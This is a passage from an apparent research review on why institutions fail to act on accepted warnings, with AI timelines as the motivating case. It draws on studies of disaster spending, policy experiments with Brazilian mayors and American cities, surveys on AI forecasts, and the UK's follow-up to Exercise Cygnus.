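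*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) suggests that voters may not have heard about prevention spending. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read arguments for relief, and it had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as others. Officials may be misjudging the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment on state legislators and the public, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect voters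 to punish such spending, provided that it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is explained.

The two sets of results are compatible because survey respondents learn about prevention before they give their opinion of it, whereas election results depend on what voters have noticed for themselves. Even if flood barriers are popular in surveys, an official gets no votes for building one that nobody hears about.

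Voters who do know about a plan may doubt that its benefits will ever arrive. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) tested this with an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension system. An earlier draft, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), gives results for the first 1,067 respondents. Everyone read about a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits a little now, to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. The experiment randomly varied whether the later trouble would come in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40.

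The delay mattered mainly to people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money. Their willingness to pay was 18 points higher (out of 100) for the near benefit than for the distant one. Among people with more trust in how the government spends money, timing made no detectable difference. This result emerged in the draft only after some searching. The three trust questions together showed no such pattern, and the difference was clearest for one measure of support among people who had received no assurance that the reform would work. The published article, which adds a second wave of respondents, still attributes the bias towards the present largely to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would keep to it. It finds little sign of plain impatience.

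If doubt is the obstacle, a firmer promise should help. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes follow-up studies in which Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the money in a trust fund. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment on the related worry that leaders may profit personally from the policies they promote. The evidence on distrust is mixed, though, because respondents in the study by Gilens and colleagues did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief.

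Preparing for advanced AI would mostly bring collective benefits at an uncertain date, and officials get little credit for this sort of spending. But this cannot explain inaction at AI companies, because voters do not choose their managers.

### Urgent work crowds out important work

Much of the writing on the warning-response gap concerns armed conflict, because the United Nations, the African Union and other bodies run systems that estimate where violence may break out. *Warning Without Response* (Monnier, Benett and colleagues) observes that existing crises make decision-makers less willing and less able to help places that face only abstract risks. There were more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, and humanitarian funding fell $32 billion short in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a review of research on intelligence warnings, likewise finds that some warnings reach an organisation's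 leaders when they are too busy to deal with them.

American disaster spending shows this kind of displacement. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending on natural hazards fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, apparently because priorities had shifted to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If new grants to fire departments count as preparedness, total spending rose to $3.55 per person, but most of those grants were connected with terrorism, the kind of disaster that had just happened.

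Putting urgent work first can be the right choice every time and still end badly. In the earlier example of a thirteen-year training reform, each year of delay caused a loss of about 0.36. Suppose an official can handle only one task a year, and every year brings an emergency that would cause a loss of 1 if neglected. The official should deal with the emergency each time, but after eleven years the delays will have caused a loss of about 4. If anyone has made a mistake, it is whoever decided not to hire a second official. The stalled follow-up to Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, may be an example.

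### Nobody owns the response

A forecast that AI will soon do most office work concerns the ministries of labour, education and finance, and each can reasonably expect another to take the lead. Each also has less reason to act than a single ministry responsible for all three areas would, because a ministry that prepares alone pays for all the preparation but would have borne only part of the loss from being unprepared.

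Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, describes two failures in which responsibility for monitoring risks was divided. Before the attacks of 11 September, the FBI and the CIA divided their work in a way that left a gap in monitoring terrorist threats inside the United States. Before the financial crisis of 2008, each regulator watched only part of an increasingly connected system. Inside the banks, the people who monitored risk often did not know about the specialised work of the small teams that designed the riskiest products.

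In *Systemic Disconnects*, Wulf and Debiel (2010) examine why regional organisations make so little use of their conflict-warning systems. They recommend that each system define whom it will alert and who must respond at each level of authority. But they suspect that the biggest obstacle is political, because governments are often unwilling or unable to react. Some governments deliberately keep the regional bodies weak. Defining responsibilities more clearly will not help much where they are vague because powerful members prefer them that way.

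### Information as a signal

Some organisations may want a forecast mainly for the impression it makes. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect information that has little bearing on their decisions, collect more after they have decided, and ask for still more while ignoring what they already have. They argued that gathering information shows other people that an organisation makes its choices rationally. They also offered more innocent reasons. Managers are more likely to get into trouble for knowing too little than for collecting too much, and organisations often scan their surroundings for surprises with no particular decision in mind. An unused forecast is therefore only weak evidence that an organisation wanted it for show.

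Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. For example, a finance ministry under pressure both to take AI seriously and to hold down spending can give a speech about AI and leave the budget unchanged. On this account, the speech may even make action less likely, because it relieves the pressure to spend.

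Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), applied similar ideas to immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. Officials used research to adjust their policies, but also to strengthen their institution's authority and to support positions they already held. In both of the latter, symbolic uses, officials care more about having the research, and being seen to have it, than about its detailed findings.

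Conflict prevention may be an example. Monnier and colleagues note that international agreements such as the Pact for the Future call for prevention, while actual measures have repeatedly fallen short. This gap fits Brunsson's account, but a similar gap would appear if governments sincerely wanted prevention and lacked the money.

### Rivals who cannot slow down alone

Competition can also stop an organisation from acting on a forecast that everyone in it believes. Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 10, and each can either race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one slows down, it earns 1 and its rival earns 9. Each company that races also imposes an expected loss of h on both companies, for example through accidents. With h = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's first in each cell.

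| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down.

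The model shows how a forecast can be alarming without changing what companies do. Racing gains a company 4 in revenue and costs it h, whatever the other does, so it will race as long as h is below 4. If a new forecast raises h from 1 to 3, the payoff from racing together falls from 3 to −1, but neither company has a reason to slow down alone. At h = 5, both would slow down without any agreement. However, a forecast of more powerful AI may also raise expected profits. If the market is worth 20, divided in the same proportions, racing gains a company 8, so it will still race at h = 5.

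In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more detailed model in which several teams trade safety for speed. They found that the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and can also grow when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

Real companies are less tightly trapped than the two in the table, because they deal with each other repeatedly, they can make agreements, and governments can regulate them. Some may not be trapped at all, because they expect to win and would race even if everyone else offered to stop. A trapped company should welcome a verifiable limit that binds all its rivals. Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to moderate its pace is what a trapped company's chief executive would say, but it fits Brunsson's account equally well because it is a statement rather than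 an action.

### Warnings that are too general

Institutions may fail to act on a warning because it does not show them what to do. Conflict-warning models find indicators that tend to precede violence, but Wulf and Debiel point out that these correlations do not reveal the chain of causes, so they are of limited use for planning an intervention. They conclude that decision-makers need information tailored to their own choices instead of general reports that conflict may break out. Monnier and colleagues similarly criticise systems that detect the start of violence without explaining it. AI timelines have the same weakness because they are broad strategic warnings. An education ministry, for example, cannot determine from them what to teach.

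More specific warnings usually come later. Meyer observes that predicting an attack six months ahead would leave a government with the most options but is very hard to do. By a few hours before the attack, the signals are stronger but few effective options remain. Asking for more detail therefore makes sense only if the detail will arrive in time to act on it.

### Telling the explanations apart

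An unchanged budget is consistent with all six explanations, and also with an institution that weighed the forecast and correctly decided not to act. Observing what happens when other conditions change can help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Explanation | What should lead to action | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reward relief | Making the benefit visible, or guaranteeing it in law | Elected bodies prepare less than similar bodies that do not face voters |
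| Urgent work comes first | Reserving staff and money, or a quiet year | Work begins, then stops when another emergency starts |
| Nobody owns the response | Giving one official the task and the authority | Each body's papers assign the task to someone else |
| Information is a signal | An audience that checks spending as well as statements | Officials cite forecasts after deciding, and their plans stay the same when the numbers change |
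| Rivals are trapped | A verified limit on every rival | Companies support binding limits, and slow down when their rivals do |
| The warning is too general | Attaching a specific measure to the same probability | The institution acts on specific forecasts and shelves general ones |

Some of these predictions conflict. If overwork is the problem, speeches and studies about AI should dwindle along with other non-urgent work. If the institution is using forecasts as signals, the speeches should continue, and may multiply, while the budget stays flat.

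Small reforms can also help separate the causes. Suppose a government puts one official in charge of preparing for AI but provides no extra staff. If work begins, divided responsibility was probably the main obstacle. If the official spends the year on other emergencies, the government lacked capacity. But several causes may operate together, and removing one may have no visible effect while others remain.

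### Hindsight and over-reaction

Most research on ignored warnings starts from a disaster and works backwards, which makes ignoring a warning look worse than it is. Suppose an agency receives 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and that preparing for any one of them costs $3 million and would avoid a loss of $20 million if the warning came true. Preparing for all of them would cost $300 million and avoid an expected loss of $200 million, so the agency should ignore them all. About 10 disasters will follow, and an inquiry into each will find that the agency was warned, but nobody will hold an inquiry into the roughly 90 warnings that didn't come true.

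Hindsight can also make warnings seem better than they were. Meyer cites research that found that many of the warnings before the genocide in Rwanda lacked detail or credibility, or did not meet the basic criteria for a warning, although writers often describe them as plentiful and high-quality.

Meyer mainly argues that researchers should study under-reaction and over-reaction together. An institution under-reacts if it fails to act early or firmly enough, given what it knew and could do at the time. It over-reacts if the threat was exaggerated or imaginary, or if a much cheaper or less risky response would have been enough. Nobody knows which happens more often. People who draw lessons only from cases of under-reaction tend to recommend more warnings and faster responses. This could lead first to costly over-reactions and then to paralysis, when there are more warnings than anyone can act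 on.

He compared three cases of apparent under-reaction (the attacks of 11 September, the 2008 financial crisis and Russia's actions against Ukraine in 2014) with three of over-reaction (the invasion of Iraq, the response to swine flu in 2009 and the closure of European airspace after a volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010). After the eruption, the authorities applied a rule that aircraft must avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Flights fell by more than 80% within three days, and the disruption cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities then changed how they measured the ash and allowed flights to resume in stages.

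Meyer found the same three factors behind under-reaction and over-reaction. Institutions applied the lessons of a vivid recent episode to a different kind of threat, they left decisions to units that dealt with only one kind of risk, or their leaders already strongly preferred a particular outcome. For instance, American central bankers had coped well when the dotcom bubble burst, which made them too confident about the housing market. Health officials' experience of avian flu, which was far more lethal than swine flu, encouraged them to respond too strongly to swine flu.

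The comparison is suggestive, but Meyer presents it as a pilot study. He chose six cases that the news media had already treated as possible fiascos. None was a well-judged response, so the study cannot show that the three factors are less common when institutions respond well.

Several of the factors that explain inaction can also produce over-reaction. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters' attention to visible threats may have led to excessive spending on airline security after 2001. Dividing responsibility can leave a threat unattended, but giving all of it to one specialised body can produce a response that ignores every other harm, as with the volcanic ash. Symbolic use of evidence can also accompany drastic action. Before the invasion of Iraq, politicians selected and distorted intelligence about Iraqi weapons to support a course they already preferred.

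The evidence on voters is less prone to hindsight bias than the rest, because Healy and Malhotra used data from nearly every American county, whether or not a disaster had struck it. Ikani criticises conflict and intelligence research for concentrating on isolated failures and for sorting warnings into successes and failures, when a warning may reduce the damage without preventing it entirely. She proposes separate grades for how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning was passed through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. But her three cases are also all events that happened: Covid-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the annexation of Crimea.

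Researchers would get a fairer sample by starting from the forecasts an institution accepted, including those that proved false, and recording what it did about each. This is easier for AI timelines than for most warnings, because many of the predicted dates have not yet passed. Researchers can record what institutions know and do now, before anyone learns which forecasts were right.

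## Experiments that give officials and the public new information

Other possible causes make it hard to show that a forecast changed a decision, but experiments can rule them out. When researchers randomly choose who receives information, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the information. Experiments on officials have mostly used evidence about which policies work, while experiments with forecasts about AI have mostly measured opinions. The two kinds of experiments therefore test different steps between receiving information, forming a belief and acting on it.

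### Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that information can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor presented trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, and explained that an effective letter states the deadline, the risk of fines and audits, and the fact that most people pay on time. Mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know whom the researchers had invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them.

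About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders by then. Attending the session raised this figure by an estimated 10 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones. The invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points, and they attributed this whole difference to the mayors who came.

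The session seems to have worked at least partly by changing beliefs. Mayors who attended, and their tax officials, later gave more accurate estimates of how much the letters raise payments. Municipalities did not make more use of financial incentives for paying taxes, so the session probably did more than make mayors eager to collect taxes. But recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked just as well. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely as others to attend and to adopt the letters, which suggests that winning votes was not the main motive. However, only 16% of the mayors were in their second and last term, too few for a precise comparison.

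In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then get the result of a real study of such a programme by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, but around a quarter of the officials did not change theirs at all.

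The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was probably too small. In a simple model of rational learning, the ratio of the weight on a study to the weight on one's earlier belief should rise in proportion to the study's sample size. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so its ratio should have been 10.9 times as high, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

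Officials whose opinion of the programmes improved were also willing to give up more of their own lottery tickets for advice on how to run one. Because the tickets were their own, the experiment does not show whether they would have spent municipal money on the programme itself.

### American cities that had run their own trials

City governments in the United States made much less use of evidence they had helped produce. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, helped city departments run randomised trials of letters, emails and other messages to residents, such as a simpler letter to people who had not paid traffic fines. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 of these trials, run by 67 departments in 30 cities, to find out whether the city used the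 new message afterwards.

Conditions for adoption were unusually good. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the teams had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. The messages raised the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Yet cities adopted a tested message in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. Forgetting does not seem to explain this, because staff who told the researchers what they remembered of the results, often years later, were right in 14 of 15 cases.

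Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 118 academics, government workers and other practitioners to predict them. A policy brief also called *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares those predictions with what the cities did.

| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The message had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
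| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive effect, statistically significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| The city had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference overall to what cities adopted, although the forecasters had expected it to matter. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but this difference could be due to chance. Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more than the forecasters expected.

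Cities seemed to use strong evidence when they had an established routine to apply it to, such as a message they already sent, though the numbers are small. They adopted 90% of the changes to existing messages that had produced a statistically significant result, compared with 45% of the other changes to existing messages. Given the totals in the table, these percentages imply that cities adopted nine of the ten successful changes to existing messages but only one of the 23 successful new messages.

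DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep their routines regardless of the evidence. If a department already sends a letter every year, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. A letter created for a trial is not part of that routine. Cities that did not adopt a new message sent nothing at all afterwards.

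Printing and postage costs cannot explain much of the gap, because it was almost the same for online messages. Differences in how well cities are run cannot explain it either, because it also appears between trials in the same city. The gap was still about 60 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the features they could measure. But trials were not randomly assigned to use existing messages, so some unmeasured difference may account for part of the gap.

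The researchers then asked city staff what would have helped. Staff answered for 25 trials in which the city had not adopted a message that worked, and 45 officials in other cities also responded. Both groups ranked support from senior decision-makers in making the work a priority first. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. One respondent called evaluation an "extra" that gets dropped when managers do not expect it. The answers fit the explanation that urgent work crowds out important work, although respondents may also find it easier to blame their superiors than themselves.

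If the effects persisted, the changes that cities adopted would improve the targeted outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points across all 73 trials. Adopting every message that worked would have tripled the average improvement to 2.70 points.

### Why the mayors seem more responsive

The Brazilian experiment suggests that evidence changes policy, while the American follow-up suggests that it often does not. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The 10-point effect in Brazil is the difference from a comparison group, but the 27% in the United States is total adoption, without a comparison group. For messages that American cities had never sent before, adoption was 12%, close to the Brazilian effect. Every session in Brazil presented the same favourable evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether weaker evidence would have persuaded fewer mayors.

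The kind of action required probably explains much of the remaining difference. The mayors heard about a cheap measure they had the authority to introduce, with a template to copy, and many municipalities already sent reminders of some kind. Most of the American trials required a department to take on a new routine after the outside team had left.

DellaVigna and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they re-analysed the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session was about ten times as persuasive for municipalities that already sent a letter and so only had to improve it. The estimate is very uncertain, and another model fitted the data about as well. Hjort and colleagues had not asked which municipalities sent letters before the convention, so DellaVigna and colleagues had to infer this from the comparison group. An earlier study of projects funded by the American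 aid agency USAID also supports the explanation. Projects that used existing distribution channels were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build new ones, though they may also have been cheaper.

If AI forecasts work the same way, a labour ministry that accepts one is more likely to adjust an existing retraining scheme than to create a new one, even if the new scheme has better evidence. Preparing for advanced AI often requires agencies to do things they have never done, so the American record on new messages may be the better guide.

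### How officials weigh good and bad news

A forecast can also lose its influence earlier, when an official reads it and adjusts their estimate too little or in the wrong way. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville measured this adjustment. If an official expects a programme to have effect m and then sees a result y, their revised estimate is m + k(y − m), where k is the weight on the new result. A rational reader sets k equal to the variance of the earlier belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects school enrolment to rise by 2 points, and a study finds 5. If the official's belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the new estimate is 3.5. If the variance of the official's belief is only a quarter of the study's, k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.6. Overconfident officials therefore learn too little even when they apply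 the formula correctly, because they underestimate the variance of their own beliefs.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Compared with the researchers, the policymakers expected aid programmes to have larger effects and were more certain of those expectations, although they knew the studies less well.

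Participants then saw hypothetical results randomly better or worse than they had expected. They gave more weight to good news than to bad, and too little weight to how precise the results were. After six typical studies, people with these biases would estimate a programme's effect at 4.5 points, whereas a rational reader with the same starting beliefs would estimate 4.1. Their margin of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow. Both biases were clearer in some analyses than in others. The preference for good news was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only answers with k between 0 and 1, and Hjort and colleagues found no such preference among Brazilian officials.

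Neither experiment tested warnings about AI, which are a different kind of bad news from a disappointing trial. Neglecting precision may matter more with AI timelines, because their ranges are so wide. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, but a timeline has no sample size that measures its precision in the same way.

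Participants in the experiment also divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Among the 308 people who did this, seeing higher estimates for cash transfers increased the share they gave to cash transfers by 7.1 percentage points. Seeing wider confidence intervals reduced that share by 8.4 points and increased the share for research by 5.7. Participants therefore responded to uncertainty partly by paying for more information, which is similar to what an institution does when it reacts to an uncertain AI timeline by commissioning a study.

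### Managers who hear that AI will replace workers

Company managers also respond to information about AI, though not always as expected. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, recruited through an online panel. Each watched one of three videos lasting about two minutes. The first summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, the second summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

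The video about displacement made managers less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it were less willing than the average manager who saw the neutral video, compared with half if it had no effect. The displacement video also reduced managers' intentions to take on or keep staff, by 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video made no significant difference on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic. Before the videos, more than 70% said they felt positive about AI.

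After hearing that AI can replace workers, these managers planned to hire fewer people, as a forecaster might expect, but they also planned to buy less AI. Merritt and colleagues think they may have been trying to preserve the status quo, since the effects were largest among those who had been planning to hire. However, the managers stated these intentions soon after watching a video, and an executive who controls the budget could overrule them.

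### Earlier dates and public opinion

Elected governments may wait for the public to demand action, so it matters whether people want more preparation when they hear that powerful AI is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth group read no forecast.

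Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job losses, and they did not increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Reading any forecast slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people supported. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job when the groups were analyzed separately. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

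The sample was large enough for these null results to be informative. If the groups were about equal in size, at 610 people each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. The results are harder to interpret as a warning-response gap, because many respondents never accepted the warning. Even those who read that AI would replace workers by 2026 hardly changed their estimates of when it would happen, so the experiment cannot show what they would have wanted if they had believed the forecast.

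A larger experiment did change how many people wanted politicians to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while others read nothing. Each statement described economic effects and promised policies to match, but none gave a dated forecast.

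Without any statement, 64% of respondents already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for particular policies didn't follow this pattern. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. This may help reconcile the experiment with that of Menon and Zhang, who asked about specific measures. A pessimistic message can persuade people that the government should do something without persuading them to support any particular measure. By the time of a follow-up survey of 2,991 respondents in December and January, even the effect on demand for intervention had disappeared.

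Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people would act. They created three real petitions on Change.org, and about 43% of respondents said they would sign one. Only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Inconvenience explains some of this gap, because respondents had to follow a link at the end of the survey and sign on another website. But signing a petition still takes far less effort than most preparation for AI.

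The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. These figures are based on what people said they would do, because the researchers could not link the signatures on the website to the statements people had read. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from campaigning on AI, since their messages may shift opinions without mobilising anyone.

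Perhaps people would support preparation if a risk felt closer to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The As-If Machine* with two policy issues, neither of them a risk from AI. They built a system in which a person and several AI models co-write a story about how an event would affect that person. In the first experiment (1,007 people), participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second (894 people), they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

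Writing a personal story made both issues feel closer, by almost the same amount. Compared with reading the expert's story, the gain was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy attitudes were much less alike:

| Comparison group | Support for science funding | Support for satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Read an expert's story on the issue | +0.16 | +0.54 |
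| Wrote about something unrelated | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

(The figures are in standard deviations.)

Making a risk feel personal therefore does not guarantee more support for a policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the issue is less politically divisive. But they also replaced the first experiment's two attitude questions with seven more detailed ones in the second, so better measurement may explain some of the difference. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue. Since 2024, AI has become more familiar and more politically divisive, which may make opinions about it harder to change.

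### Short readings for AI specialists

Specialists might respond better to a technical argument than the public does. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academic researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Three of the passages were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose passage described a dramatic scenario in the near future. A fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI.

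Concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size gives a good chance of detecting only effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations. The survey therefore shows that no passage changed views dramatically, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

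Before the readings, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of risks other than AGI, or they may have shared the general concern but seen no need to act yet. One respondent objected that a passage's writers "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints". A more vivid account of a forecast's conclusion is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects the method behind it.

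A longer event seems to have had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University in which 60% of attendees with little knowledge of the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, and 96% of those who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a sceptical civil servant would react.

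At Harvard, newcomers responded the most, as they did in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues. An institution that has already endorsed an AI forecast is not new to it, so repeating the forecast will probably have a smaller effect than these averages.

### From individual decisions to large budgets

A reminder letter costs little, and a municipality can stop sending it at any time. Officials may reasonably want much more evidence before they build a laboratory, retrain a large workforce or delay a profitable product. Hjort and colleagues suggest that future experiments study more expensive policies, such as programmes for young children.

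Large decisions also require several people to agree. Suppose a new programme needs approval from a minister, the finance ministry and the legislature, and each has an independent 50% chance of approving it. The programme then has a 12.5% chance of going ahead. If a briefing raises the minister's chance of approving it to 60%, the programme's chance rises only to 15%, so a 10-point effect on one person becomes a 2.5-point effect on the institution's decision. Real decision-makers influence one another, which could make the effect larger or smaller. In Brazil, mayors passed the information to their tax officials, but they all worked in the same administration and had no competing budgets to defend.

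Researchers would also struggle to repeat the Brazilian experiment with larger institutions, because there are too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 32% to 42%, they would need about 360 organisations in each group, even if every organisation invited to the briefing attended. The world has fewer than 200 national governments, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Those companies also watch one another closely, so briefing one could change how the others behave and spoil the comparison.

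Experiments that provide new information are a limited test of the warning-response gap, because the gap concerns people who already believe a warning. The follow-up of American cities is a closer test, since many of the staff knew their messages had worked. A more direct experiment would take agencies that have publicly accepted a forecast and offer a random half of them a ready-made measure that fits an existing programme. If those agencies acted more often than the others, the lack of a practical next step was probably part of the problem.

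Short experiments may also underestimate the effects of forecasts. Research can influence policy by gradually changing how officials think, or by persuading donors and citizens, who then put pressure on officials. A forecast that spread this way over ten years would also reach the comparison group, so an experiment would find no difference between the groups even if both had changed their plans. For large budgets, there is better evidence in the records of what particular institutions bought, built and staffed after accepting a warning.

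## Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

A public inquiry can sometimes follow a large institution for years after it accepts a warning, which experiments cannot do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry can demand documents and sworn evidence, and it gathered more than 200 witness statements and over 18,000 relevant documents for its first report. *Module 1 report* (2024), by the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, uses this evidence to trace what British officials did between a pandemic rehearsal in 2016 and the arrival of Covid-19.

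### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from UK government departments, the health services, local emergency teams and six prisons spent three days rehearsing for an influenza pandemic. The exercise, called Cygnus, was set in the seventh week of a fictional outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

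The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and four broader conclusions. One conclusion was that British plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with deaths could not expand quickly enough. Some organisations had planned without consulting each other, and participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans.

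Cygnus was an unusually specific warning. Unlike an AI timeline, it gave the government a list of gaps to fill. If vagueness were the main reason institutions fail to act on warnings, the follow-up to Cygnus should have gone well.

In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, told a subcommittee of the National Security Council that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. Ministers agreed that officials should consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that existing plans would not cope, and the subcommittee never met again.

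In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by officials from the Cabinet Office (which coordinates the government) and the Department of Health. Its work plan covered health care, social care, deaths, staff absence and a draft emergency law. It left out all three tasks that ministers had agreed in February.

By August Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergencies, was warning that "there remains a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 two ministers, Jeremy Hunt and David Lidington, wrote to colleagues that a lot had been achieved but more remained to be done. They promised a further update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing everything.

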